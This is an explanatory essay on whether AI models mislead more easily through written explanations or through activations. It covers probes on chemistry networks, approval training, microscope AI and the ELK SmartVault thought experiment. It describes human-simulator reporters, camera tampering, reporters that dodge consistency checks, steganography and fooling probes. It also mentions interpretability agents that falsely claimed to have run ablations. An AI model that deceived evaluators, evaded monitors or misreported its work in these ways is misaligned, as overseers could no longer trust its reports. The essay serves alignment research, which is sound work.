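# Can an AI mislead us more easily through its written explanations or through its internal activations?

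## Written explanations and activations as two sources on what a model knows

A neural network is a program that learns from examples. During training, software adjusts a large set of numbers inside it, called weights, until its outputs fit the data. Chemists use such networks to predict whether a new drug will be toxic. A network that predicts well has learned something about toxicity, possibly something no chemist has written down, and people can find out what it has learned in two ways. If the network can produce language, it can write a theory of why the drug is harmful. Researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while making a prediction and search for ones that correlate with toxicity. Each is a channel, a route by which people learn what a system knows. AI safety researchers disagree about which channel is more likely to leave people with a false belief.

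### The example of drug toxicity

Language models already write such theories. In *CoTox*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o each drug's chemical name and a list of the biological processes the drug affects. They told it to go through the processes, look for supporting features in the chemical structure, and use both to explain how the drug might cause six kinds of harm, with a verdict of toxic or non-toxic for each. Across 548 drugs, the verdicts averaged an F1 score of 0.663 (the measure penalises both false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). The better of two conventional prediction models scored 0.619. The scores measure only the verdicts, so a correct verdict counts as a success even if the model invented the mechanism.

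An account like this is an explicit theory, meaning a statement or set of statements, in words, mathematics or code, that a system puts forward to explain data. It may come from a different network than the one that made the prediction. *TxGemma* (Wang, Schmidgall and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google DeepMind model of the same name. One version only predicts drug properties, and another also converses and gives reasons based on molecular structure. The predicting version converses poorly, so the developers trained the other on a mixture containing 70% general instruction data. If a chemist takes a prediction from the first version and the reason for it from the second, the explanation comes from a network that did not make the prediction.

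The other source is the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes internally for each input. Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, a network that learned from the text notation of molecules without being told which were toxic. They took 768 activations per molecule from one layer and fitted a logistic regression to predict whether the molecule damages mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. The regression multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. A small classifier like this, trained to read one property from activations, is called a probe. The probe scored about 0.60, where 1 is perfect, so the activations carried some information about toxicity, but far from enough to rely on.

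Cohen and colleagues then re-expressed the same activations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the 768 numbers as a few active "features" from a dictionary of 6,144. The regression predicted equally well from these features, but it used only 19 of them, compared with 213 of the original numbers.

Researchers can easily read too much into a probe's success. They supply the labels, and the probe learns whatever combination of activations best reproduces them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a plain probe identifies only what someone can decode from the activations. To find out whether the network uses that information, researchers have to change the activations and see how the output changes. Cohen and colleagues did this for chemical groups. When they set the feature for a carbonyl group to zero, the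 network reconstructed the molecule without that group. Their toxicity result, however, rests on prediction alone. Even an untrained network passes along some information about its input, so *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models* (2025), which probed for 36 molecular properties, measured each probe's improvement over a probe on the same network with random weights.

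### Prior, likelihood and posterior

To judge whether a written theory misleads, one needs some idea of what a good report would have looked like. Probability theory supplies one. Suppose a drug injures the liver and there are two theories: the drug itself does the damage, or a breakdown product does. The prior is the probability of each theory before the new data come in, say 0.8 and 0.2. Then an experiment finds injury only in animals that break the drug down quickly. The likelihood is the probability of that finding if the theory is true, say 0.1 for the drug itself and 0.6 for the breakdown product. The posterior, the probability of a theory once the data have come in, is proportional to prior times likelihood:

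- the drug itself: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08
- a breakdown product: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

Dividing each by their sum, 0.20, gives posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6. The theory that was much less probable at first is now the more probable one, and the other remains a serious possibility.

The priors in this example are invented. A more principled choice makes a theory's prior depend on its length. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) adopts a version in which each additional bit needed to state a theory halves its prior, so ten extra bits divide it by 1,024.

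An honest system reports what it considers most probable, here the breakdown product with a probability of 0.6, whereas a truthful system reports what is true. The two reports can differ because the data may be misleading. Reading the activations doesn't help in that case, because a probe that reads the network's estimate perfectly will reproduce the same mistake.

### Training on prediction error and training on approval

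Whether a system ends up reporting anything like the posterior depends on what its training rewards. Suppose a network is trained on prediction error and outputs a probability *p* that a drug is toxic. The penalty is −ln *p* if the drug proves toxic and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not, regardless of what anyone thinks of the answer. If 30 in 100 drugs of some type are toxic, a network that always answers 0.3 has an average penalty of about 0.61, compared with 0.69 for always answering 0.5 and 0.93 for a reassuring 0.05. The average penalty is lowest when the network reports the true frequency.

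Approval training scores a system on how favourably people or models judge its output. A rater might compare two explanations of the liver injury and pick the better one, and the software then adjusts the weights to make similar explanations more common. This encourages accuracy when raters can check the mechanism, but otherwise it encourages whatever they find convincing. If they find the direct-damage theory easier to follow, the system may learn to write it nearly every time, even though that theory's posterior probability is only 0.4. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that learning from human feedback rewards outputs for their effect on the evaluator's preferences.

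Most chat models have gone through both kinds of training, starting with prediction. But they learned to predict text, and people write false things. A model can therefore accurately predict what people write online about a drug and still make poor predictions about the drug itself.

### The argument against written theories

The case for preferring activations needs five premises.

1. Training scored the written theory by readers' reactions to it.
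2. On the questions where people most need a model's help, they cannot check the answer, so their reactions depend on how convincing the text is.
3. The most convincing theory is sometimes not the most probable one.
4. Nobody scored the activations by how they look to a reader. Training shaped them as working parts of a calculation that had to come out right.
5. Researchers can interpret activations well enough that their own errors do not cancel the advantage.

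It follows that, for the same model and the same question, the written theory is a riskier source than the activations. The argument doesn't assume that the model intends to mislead. To mislead is to cause a false belief in a reader, intentionally or not. To deceive, as the term is used here, is to mislead because the false belief serves a goal of the system, though other definitions exist. A model that writes the direct-damage theory out of trained habit misleads its readers. If the false theory also helped it towards some goal, such as getting the drug approved, it would be deceiving them. Much of the argument's appeal is that its premises cover both cases.

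Versions of this view are common among people who study network internals. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) generally favours learning about models by conversing with them, but concedes that this method relies on the model's cooperation and that inspecting internals may be better suited to high-stakes audits for deception.

Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, start from the same worry and test how much looking inside a model helps. They trained 720 copies of a small language model to make yes-or-no decisions by a hidden rule. In one scenario, the rule might depend on the level of oversight and whether logging was switched off. Some copies learned to explain their true rule, some learned no explanation, and some learned to confidently cite unrelated factors. Other language models then had to predict each copy's decisions from ten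 examples, with or without extra help.

When accurate explanations were available, reading them worked as well as or better than every method of inspecting internals. When explanations were missing or false, internal methods that estimate how strongly each input factor pushes the decision raised accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points. Methods that describe what the activations represent, such as sparse autoencoders, did not reliably help. Zhong and colleagues' analysis suggests this is because those readings mostly reflected which factor was present and its value, and contained little information about whether the decision depended on it.

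That is weak support for the fifth premise. The models were small and the rules simple, which should have made the inspectors' job easier than it would be in practice. The experiment doesn't measure how often explanations go wrong in ordinary training, because Zhong and colleagues planted the false ones on purpose. It shows that the same model can produce a misleading text and an uninformative set of activations, in which case a reader gains little by turning from one to the other.

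### Three claims inside "the model chooses its words"

People often summarize the argument by saying that a model chooses its words but not its activations. The word "chooses" combines three claims, and some of them could be true even if others are false.

Training on human approval favours text for its effect on readers. It changes activations too, since the same weights produce both, but the score depends on the words and not on how any layer looks to a probe. If developers add a probe's reading to the training score, training also favours activations for how they look to the probe. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger quotes a warning from Olah, a pioneer of research on network internals, and his co-authors that a model optimised to look right in an inspection tool may end up fooling the tool's users. Readers' approval can also affect how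 activations are interpreted, without changing the network. Barez and colleagues observe that researchers often accept an interpretation of internals because it seems plausible, without testing it rigorously. The interpretation has then been selected for its appeal to readers, as an approved explanation is, even if the activations have not.

Many wordings fit the same knowledge, so something other than the knowledge has to settle which one appears. A model with posteriors of 0.4 and 0.6 can write "probably a breakdown product", write "direct damage remains possible", or leave out the second theory, and each choice gives the reader a different impression. Activations are no more constrained than text in this respect, because the weights and the input completely determine both once the random sampling that chat systems normally use is switched off. Training leaves room for variation in both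 the text and the activations. Barez and colleagues note that two networks with identical behaviour can carry out radically different computations. Researchers also have a choice in how they describe what they find, as with the 213 activations and the 19 features that predicted toxicity equally well.

The remaining claim is that the model can deliberately adjust its output while running, by working out what a reader would conclude from each option and choosing accordingly. Doing this with text requires no unusual ability, since predicting how people respond to sentences is close to what language models learn in the first place. Doing it with activations is harder, because the model would have to account for someone reading a particular layer and change the numbers there without disrupting its own calculation. If later layers need the toxicity signal to reach the verdict, suppressing it reduces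 accuracy. We can rely on this protection only as far as we have evidence that later layers do need the signal, and a plain probe provides none. A network could in principle alter the numbers the probe reads and keep a working copy elsewhere, though it would take experiments to find out whether real models can do this.

Written explanations and activations differ least in freedom and most in selection by readers, where the difference depends on what developers do.

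### Scientist AI and microscope AI

LawZero, the nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, trusts explicit theories. Its proposed system, Scientist AI, would generate theories in proportion to their posterior probability rather than their appeal to readers. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes the trouble with current assistants to training them to please, not to their use of language. Without that training, the first premise no longer holds.

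The positive case for using words comes from human science. Scientists write their theories in language and mathematics that other people can follow, and those theories still explain a great deal of data. A person could question any step of a written theory and ask for a more detailed justification. Weights and activations, however well they predict, are "not interpretable by default", as Bengio and colleagues write in their 2025 proposal. They concede that a neural network would still turn theories into answers, and that its quick answers, which are often more precise, would generally not be fully interpretable.

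With microscope AI, by contrast, developers train a network purely to predict data, never deploy it to act, and use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned. People then act on that knowledge themselves. Nick Cammarata coined the name, and Hubinger's 2019 post describes the idea as Hubinger understood it from Olah. Olah's example is Google Translate. Ordinary users want its translations, but a microscope would give a linguist access to what the system has learned about language in order to translate. Applied to drugs, the method would be used to understand toxicity rather than to get the network's verdicts.

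Olah was motivated less by distrust of written explanations than by wanting an alternative to building agents, systems that pursue goals by acting in the world. He saw a model's internals as a source of new knowledge, though he agreed that models used this way, as "microscopes", would probably lose out to agents. He was more hopeful than most about how readable large networks would be. He expected the concepts inside them to become clearer as models improved, up to roughly human level, and then to become crisp but alien.

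In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), Hubinger added a safety check to microscope AI, in which developers watch the network for signs of optimisation (a search for actions that achieve some goal) and halt training if they find any. He warned that a network may have to run such a search just to answer a question like "what is the best action for this person?", so there may be no clear line between modelling and optimising. He also warned that a network might become deceptive before the tools could detect the change. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still lists microscope AI among the applications with unsolved problems.

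In the chemistry work, Cohen and colleagues found a feature that responded to only three compounds in their data, two of them close relatives and the third structurally quite different. The researchers couldn't tell from the activations what the three had in common, so they looked the compounds up in chemical databases. They found that all three act on opioid receptors and concluded that the feature relates to that shared effect. They may well be right, but this is their own interpretation, based on three molecules, and other chemists receive it as a written explanation.

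## The SmartVault: a reporter that says what people would believe

The researchers who linked a feature of a chemistry network to opioid receptors had to work out the feature's meaning by hand. Developers could instead train a network to read activations and answer questions about them in ordinary language. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, uses a thought experiment about a vault to show how this could go wrong.

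The SmartVault holds a diamond. Its defences have too many moving parts for people to operate, so an AI system operates them. One network, the predictor, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts the footage that would follow. The system searches through many action sequences for one whose forecast footage people rate well.

A plan can rate well even if it loses the diamond. Putting a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, or swapping the diamond for a good fake, earns the same rating as stopping the thief. This can happen without any wish to deceive, because the search keeps whichever plan looks best. More cameras would help until some plan fooled all of them, and Christiano and colleagues didn't want to rely on an arms race against the system that guards the diamond.

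The predictor's computation, however, must reflect the trick, because otherwise it could not predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the thief has left. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of what a network "knows", but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the network's computation tracks the fact, and that this tracking improves the network's predictions. A plain probe's success is not enough to establish this.

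Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training a system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer. Christiano and colleagues restrict it to simple questions such as whether the diamond is in the room. If the answer is no, people can reject the plan without learning how the trick worked.

### Two reporters with the same training score

The obvious approach is to add a reporter, an extra output that answers questions about the vault. It shares the predictor's internal computation, so it can use whatever information the predictor has computed. Developers collect cases simple enough for people to be sure what happened, ask "Is the diamond in the room?" and train the reporter to give the same answers as people. They hope it will still answer correctly when plans are too complicated for anyone to follow.

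Two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The direct translator answers from the predictor's own representation of the vault. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the direct translator checks whether any point inside the vault contains the diamond. The human simulator uses only the actions and the footage from the predictor to infer what a human evaluator would believe, and gives that as its answer.

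| Camera | Diamond | What people conclude | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Intact | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Tampered with, visibly | Gone | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Tampered with, invisibly | Present | Present | Present | Present |
| Tampered with, invisibly | Gone | Present | Gone | Present |

The reporters disagree only in the last row, where the theft leaves no trace that people can see. Developers cannot build a training set from such cases, because nobody would label them correctly. In every other row, both reporters match the human answer, so both penalties are zero.

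Labeling mistakes make matters worse by favoring the human simulator. Suppose the training data includes a theft that people couldn't see, labeled "present". Training penalizes the direct translator because it outputs "gone", but not the human simulator, which reproduces the mistake. Christiano and colleagues think developers could reduce such errors to a tolerable level, for instance by training an AI critic to point out how a label might be wrong and dropping the cases where people then become unsure. They worry more about the tie between the two reporters, which remains even if every label is correct.

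The same ambiguity arises when people train a chatbot to be truthful. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, the trainer asks what happens when you break a mirror and marks "seven years of bad luck" as wrong. The chatbot may learn to tell the truth or to say what this kind of questioner believes, since both would get the same marks.

Both reporters in the SmartVault have full access to the predictor's activations. The human simulator doesn't use the ones that represent the diamond's location, because it can score perfectly without them. A reporter is in effect a large probe whose labels come from people, as a toxicity probe's labels come from researchers. The argument for trusting activations depends on nobody having selected them for how they look to a reader. Even if that is true of every activation in the predictor, the reporter can still mislead people,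 because training selected it for agreeing with them.

### Penalties on the human simulator

Human answers don't distinguish the two reporters, so Christiano and colleagues looked for a difference in how the reporters work. Training could then penalize a property that only the human simulator has. They tested each idea in a game between a "builder", who proposes a training method, and a "breaker", who describes a possible world in which the method would produce a bad reporter. They rejected a proposal if the breaker found one coherent failure, however unlikely. The counterexamples therefore show that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but not that it would fail on a real network.

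A penalty on complexity may not rule out the human simulator. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason, while the direct translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to human ones. But that dictionary can become enormous if the concepts are very different. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid on which cells live or die according to three simple rules. Their imagined predictor tracks individual cells, while the people in this world see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000 and think in terms of objects that drift or flicker. The direct translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, so its size grows in proportion to the size of the objects. The human simulator stores only how the objects behave, so it grows more slowly and is the simpler program if the objects are large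 enough.

The human simulator can also be faster than the direct translator, since checking every cell in a pattern takes longer than reasoning about coarse counts. Even so, Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time. The predictor has already worked out what happened, and the direct translator can reuse that result, whereas the human simulator has to reason from the footage for each question. They could not rule out that someone might devise training questions hard enough to give the direct translator a lasting advantage.

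A related penalty applies to reporters that depend on late stages of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes what the thief does before it computes the footage, so the penalty is meant to fall on a reporter that relies on the footage. The breaker responds with a thief who first rigs the camera so that no viewer will ever notice anything, and only then decides whether to steal. Once the predictor has computed the rigging, it is certain that people will believe the diamond is safe, but it needs more computation to determine whether the diamond is actually safe. The penalty therefore favors the reporter that says what people would believe.

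Consistency checks compare a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose that a harmless-looking pattern of memory use helps to corrupt the camera. When the pattern occurs, the predictor gives a 49% probability to tampering and a 1% probability to the vault stopping the thief, so the diamond looks safe about half the time. People don't know what the pattern does and give each of these explanations 1%. The human simulator therefore gives each about 50% whenever the diamond looks safe. Averaged over all cases with the pattern, it reports 25% for tampering and 25% for real safety, but only 0.5% for both together. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator reports 49%, 1% and an overlap of about 0.5%, as expected for unrelated events. An auditor could therefore detect the human simulator by the unexpected correlation between its answers.

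A bad reporter could learn which correlations auditors look for and adjust its answers to remove them. That takes extra computation, perhaps more than answering honestly would, but Christiano and colleagues call their argument "very far from watertight". Christiano put the chance that a solution exists for the worst case at perhaps 50%. For practical use, the group would train many reporters with different penalties and distrust a plan if any of them reported tampering. A reporter that fails on hard cases probably fails by giving the answer people would give, so if even one reporter raises an alarm that no human would have raised, it deserves attention.

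### The prize entries

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to take the builder's role and propose methods. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, mostly for methods that survived the known counterexamples. The center found new counterexamples to those methods.

Many entrants started from a pair of cases with identical footage. In one the diamond is safe, and in the other a thief has taken it and hacked the camera to hide the theft. Only the direct translator's answer depends on whether the diamond is there, so the entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, or respond more to changes in the predictor's internal state. This fails because people who watch the footage are not completely certain. Suppose they would give a 95% chance that the diamond is safe. A reporter can then answer "safe" in 95% of such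 cases and "gone" in the rest, using the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness. Its answers change with the activations and are hard to predict from the footage, but they don't depend on whether the diamond is there. For the same reason, an explanation's sensitivity to activations does not prove that it is honest.

Better entries proposed rewarding variation in the reporter's answers only when it was useful to a second AI system, which would try to use the answers for a task such as reconstructing the predictor's activations. Random answers would presumably be little help. But a reporter can pass information to the second system through its choice of phrasing (steganography). If developers strip out the phrasing, the reporter can instead encode information in its answers to questions that the footage leaves open, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The second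 system could then reconstruct the activations well even if the answers contained nothing true about the vault.

Another proposal resembles the experiment in which researchers changed a chemistry network's activations and watched the output. Developers would alter the predictor's internal state just enough to change the reporter's answer about the diamond, rerun the rest of the predictor's computation, and check whether the reporter's other answers still made sense. The Alignment Research Center described a reporter that could pass this test. It checks one spot in the network for interference, treats any it finds as a code for the imaginary scenario the developers want, and gives the answers a person would give about that scenario. A search for the smallest sufficient change would end up altering that spot, because doing so is a smaller change than realistically removing the diamond from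 the predictor's internal state, so the example is less contrived than it sounds.

Some entrants relied on continuity instead. In one example, a series of thieves raise a screen in front of the camera, each faster than the last, until one raises it between two frames. The direct translator answers almost identically for the last two thieves, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "present". Penalising abrupt switches would catch the human simulator if similar situations always produced similar activations, but they may not. A predictor that describes the world internally in something like sentences could represent opposite situations with activations that differ only by a "not".

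### AI-written science as a remedy

The human simulator gives wrong answers only when people would be wrong about the vault. If people understood the vault as well as the predictor does, they would detect every theft, the last row of the table would be empty, and the simulator would answer correctly. So developers could improve people's understanding instead of changing the reporter.

A modest version has a person operate the vault, try to fool the other observers, and then label the case truthfully. Suppose the camera software has a hundred weaknesses that someone could think of. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong. But a reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred gets it right without using the predictor's information about the diamond. That reporter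 will still miss an attack based on physics that no person knows, such as a transistor effect that corrupts memory under conditions that look harmless.

To understand such attacks, people would have to learn the physics, and AI systems could help them. The assistants would propose hypotheses, design and run experiments, and explain the results until people understood plans they couldn't follow before. People could then use what they had learned to operate the vault and label much harder cases. The assistants' explanations might be misleading, but Christiano and colleagues give the remedy the benefit of the doubt. They assume that developers have made the assistants honest with methods such as debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, or by breaking hard questions into pieces that people can check.

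Christiano and colleagues' counterexample is that science may need more computing than gradient descent to reach the same knowledge. The predictor learned by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, and nobody has to understand the adjustments. Reaching the same knowledge through science requires steps that people can follow, and there is no particular reason to expect both methods to need the same amount of computing. They ask us to compare a more powerful successor to AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does. The system that explains could easily need far more computing to train.

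The Alignment Research Center wants a solution that costs only slightly more than training the unsafe system, because developers may skip an expensive one. Under that limit, people may be unable to understand some of the facts the predictor represents. *Prizes for ELK proposals* states that the "human" in the thought experiment has already had all the AI help that the computing budget allows. People could understand the missing facts eventually, but not within that budget.

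This argument rests on plausibility, and Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that it could be wrong. Someone might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can learn. The assistants also don't have to explain everything the predictor knows, only enough for people to recognise tampering. But the remedy fails if even one gap permits an invisible theft, and the SmartVault's search is likely to find such a gap, because people would give the highest rating to a plan that exploits what they don't understand. I also expect the remedy to work best where it is least needed, because if assisted science could keep up with the predictor using modest extra resources, people could judge the plans themselves and would need a reporter mainly to save time.

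Some contest entrants proposed training the reporter on the judgments of evaluators who had more and more time for scientific study. They hoped it would extrapolate beyond what people had learned so far and report the truth. But it might extrapolate only a little, and simulate an evaluator who has studied longer than any real one and can still be fooled.

Christiano and colleagues also considered letting gradient descent find the theory. In this approach, called imitative generalization, software searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would let them predict the footage best, and people then adopt it. The search also penalizes changes that people find improbable. But the best theory may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond" or "thief", in which case people would predict the footage very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was in the room.

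It would be as if aliens simulating our universe handed us the code. We would have a complete and correct theory of our world but would still need to find ourselves in it. Christiano and colleagues suspect that the right match between the code and familiar objects might be obvious once someone found it, and that finding it might take years, whereas discovering the code ourselves would have taken tens of thousands of years. They could not describe how people would confirm that the match was correct for whatever theory they received.

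### Theories that readers judge

Training a model on raters' approval of its explicit theories, such as accounts of why a drug injures the liver, creates the same tie. The model can do well by writing the most probable theory, or by predicting which theory the raters would accept after seeing the same data and writing that. The two strategies score equally where raters can check the mechanism. Where they can't, a model that writes the most probable theory can score lower than one that predicts what raters would accept, for the same reason that the direct translator scores lower when labels contain mistakes. A 2026 proof shows more generally that even correct feedback doesn't guarantee honesty. Scientist AI's designers respond to the problem by removing approval from the score.

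Raters could reward a theory for helping them predict new results, not just for being plausible. The Alignment Research Center considered this for the SmartVault and concluded that it favours the human simulator. The human simulator already has the forecast footage and describes a world that works the way people expect, so people who reason from its description correctly predict the footage they will see. A model that can forecast next month's liver tests could likewise write a false mechanism that leads toxicologists to predict exactly those results. This takes more computation than writing a merely plausible theory. It is also harder if readers choose the experiment after the model has submitted its theory, because the model must then have anticipated their choice.

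Writing theories is harder than the task in ELK. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who attribute flu to miasma, or bad air, and an AI system that knows about viruses. They don't require the system to teach these people germ theory, because ELK covers only questions that people already understand. An explicit theory is valuable mainly when it goes beyond such questions, so even a perfect solution to ELK would leave open whether the model's new concepts were honest. People could still ask the model about the theory's consequences for familiar things, such as whether the animals in a trial will survive.

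### Whether ELK is a separate problem

One contributor to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment researchers, argued that ELK reduces to one of two other projects. If the reporter is meant to give true answers about the vault, someone has to establish what is true, so developers still have to automate science. If it is meant to report the predictor's beliefs, true or false, someone has to work out what the predictor's activations represent. This is interpretability work, which the contributor thought developers should automate.

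The argument draws on a point from logic. Given a large network and a list of sentences that people hold true, there may be many dictionaries that match words to parts of the network and make every sentence true, including some that match "diamond" to the part representing eggs. Training on people's answers favours whichever dictionary agrees with people most often. A reporter could therefore follow its dictionary faithfully and still mislead us because the dictionary is wrong.

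The claim about science seems mistaken to me. Christiano and colleagues count an answer as a failure only if the model has better information, so a direct translator that passes on the predictor's own errors hasn't failed. The translator doesn't have to do any physics either, since the predictor has already done it. Science becomes relevant when developers try to get correct labels for cases that fool people, which is one of several remedies. A comment on *elk shaving*, a LessWrong post that criticizes ELK as too narrow, makes the similar point that ELK is largely an attempt to get past the limits of debate and related methods.

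The claim about interpretability is much stronger, and Christiano and colleagues accept most of it. If a single neuron tracked the diamond, researchers could find it by hand. In the hard cases, the diamond corresponds to a very complicated function of the activations, and a reporter can "make up" whatever structure the researchers are looking for. The researchers then need a rule for deciding which interpretation is correct, and a rule that worked in every case would itself solve ELK. Automated interpretability has the same problem.

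The contributor proposes that interpretability experts explain pieces of the predictor, from small to large, and that the reporter learn to give their explanations. The experts would also track each concept from when it first appeared in training, when the network was simpler. This improves on asking people who have only watched a video, because experts examine the predictor's structure and are harder to fool. But the contributor concedes that the reporter would copy the experts' systematic errors. It could again become a human simulator that says what an expert would believe.

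To avoid that, researchers need a standard that doesn't depend on what experts find convincing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that one exists because networks contain implicit explanations and how well an explanation fits a network is well defined. If they are right, researchers could score an interpretation against the network itself and detect many invented structures. Someone would still have to decide which part of a faithful explanation to call "diamond", as with the aliens' code.

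AI agents already do interpretability research and report their results to people in writing. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that by 2025 the bottleneck had shifted from running experiments to reviewing and trusting the agents. It describes agents that claimed to have done ablations (removing part of a network to see what changes) when the code showed they had not. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, therefore built AI evaluators that examine the code and data alongside the paper.

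Such checks can expose an experiment that never took place, but they help less if an agent runs a real experiment, finds a feature that tracks "people will think the diamond is there", and labels it "the diamond is there". Telling the two apart requires test cases in which people are wrong about the diamond, and the test's designer has to know which cases those are.

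## A 2026 proof that correct feedback does not guarantee honesty

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that correct labels alone can't guarantee an honest system if nothing in the training method favours one high-scoring system over another. Under that condition, developers who can't label the hard cases can't ensure honesty just by adding correct labels on easier ones. The proof extends the SmartVault's tie between two reporters to other questions and evaluators, and it identifies the assumption a solution would have to break.

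### The weather reporter

Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams to describe training. In these diagrams, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. Chance variables stand for facts about the world, decision variables for a system's choices, and utility variables for the scores that training is meant to raise. Arrows into a decision variable show what information the system has when it chooses.

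The running example is an AI weather reporter. It receives a question *Q* and measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind speed, and its decision *D* is an answer. Sunshine, *Y*, affects the measurements, so the diagram has arrows from *Y* to all three. The utility *U* is 1 if the question asks for a measurement and the answer matches it, and 0 otherwise. No instrument records sunshine, and the developers see only the same measurements as the AI, so they can't check an answer about sunshine directly, and the diagram has no arrow from *Y* to *U*.

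A variable is observable for a decision if an arrow leads from it directly into that decision. All other variables are latent, though the system may be able to infer them. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, but the planet stayed latent for them until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. The same fact can be latent for one party and observable for another. An AI system can also know more than people with the same observations. For example, a drone and its operator may both receive laser range data that only the drone can interpret.

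In this framework, an agent is anything that supplies a policy (a rule for choosing answers) for every change in the probabilities the diagram describes. It is robustly capable if each policy earns the highest possible expected utility under its corresponding change. Suppose the wind gauge jams and always shows "no wind", while the developers check answers about wind against another station. A robustly capable reporter that learns of the fault stops repeating the gauge's reading and estimates the wind from the other measurements.

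### When honest answers are true

Let *x* be everything the agent observes, *P* the probabilities in the real environment and *B* the probabilities in the agent's own model of it. For a question about *Y*:

- The answer *y* is truthful if *Y* = *y*.
- The answer *y* is honest if *B*(*Y* = *y* | *x*) is at least as high as *B*(*Y* = *y*′ | *x*) for every alternative *y*′.

The definition of honesty requires only a best guess, so a weather reporter that gives sunshine a 60% probability is honest if it answers "sunny" without mentioning the 60%.

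Friedl and colleagues use football referees to show that someone can be honest without being truthful. One referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their rare mistakes. His call is honest but false, and nobody with his information could have done better. Another referee wrongly believes that his linesmen take bribes, so he overrules a correct call. He is also honest, but his mistake comes from a wrong model of the situation, since the information he received was good.

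Theorem 4.1 gives two conditions that together exclude both kinds of error. First, the observations must determine the answer, meaning that for every *x* that can occur, some value *y* has *P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*) = 1. Second, the agent must be capable enough. Under these conditions, the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof builds on an earlier theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, who also co-wrote the proof. The theorem shows that an agent which adapts almost optimally to every change must have an almost accurate model of what causes what. If the agent never loses more than δ in expected utility compared with the best policy, its probabilities are wrong by at most *C*δ, where *C* is a constant that depends on the environment. The true answer has probability 1, so the agent assigns it a probability of at least 1 − *C*δ. Once *C*δ falls below one half, the true answer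 is the agent's best guess, and an honest agent will give it.

Developers usually can't observe a system's beliefs, but they can check some facts, which is a reason to reward true answers. Rewarding truth works even for the referee with fallible linesmen. If a perfect video check scored every call, his best strategy would be to report his best guess.

When a real model falls short of the capability threshold, as can happen, a true label may contradict what the model believes. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) tested this with exam questions that a model got wrong in all ten attempts, mostly with the same wrong answer. The researchers trained the model to say whether its previous answer had been true. Training on factually correct admissions that contradicted the model's apparent belief mostly failed to make it more honest elsewhere. Much of the benefit returned when the admissions matched that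 belief instead, even though they were factually wrong.

### Mistakes that an agent can learn

In practice the score comes from an evaluator, which may be a person or a program. Let *E* be the answer the evaluator judges correct, so that *U* = 1 if *D* = *E*. Friedl and colleagues call an agent an evaluation simulator if it gives whatever answer the evaluator would judge correct. The human simulator is the special case where the evaluator is a person.

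Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. A mistake is learnable if the agent's observations point to one answer as most probably true and to a different one as the evaluator's most probable verdict:

argmax *P*(*Y* = *y* | *x*) ≠ argmax *P*(*E* = *y* | *x*)

Here "argmax" means the value of *y* with the highest probability. If the evaluator makes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Suppose an agent judges computer code, and a program has a 90% chance of containing a bug but an 80% chance of getting an engineer's approval. Answering "correct" earns 0.8 on average, and "incorrect" earns 0.2. A robustly capable agent by definition chooses the higher-scoring answer, so it says "correct". But because its model of the world is accurate, its best guess is that the program has a bug, which makes its answer dishonest.

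Random slips do less damage. If the engineer notices the bug but presses the wrong key one time in ten, "incorrect" still earns 0.9 on average, so the honest answer remains best. This tolerance depends on the agent giving a single answer. If it reported probabilities and training scored them with the logarithmic penalty, its best report would be a 90% chance of a bug, even if it was certain there was one.

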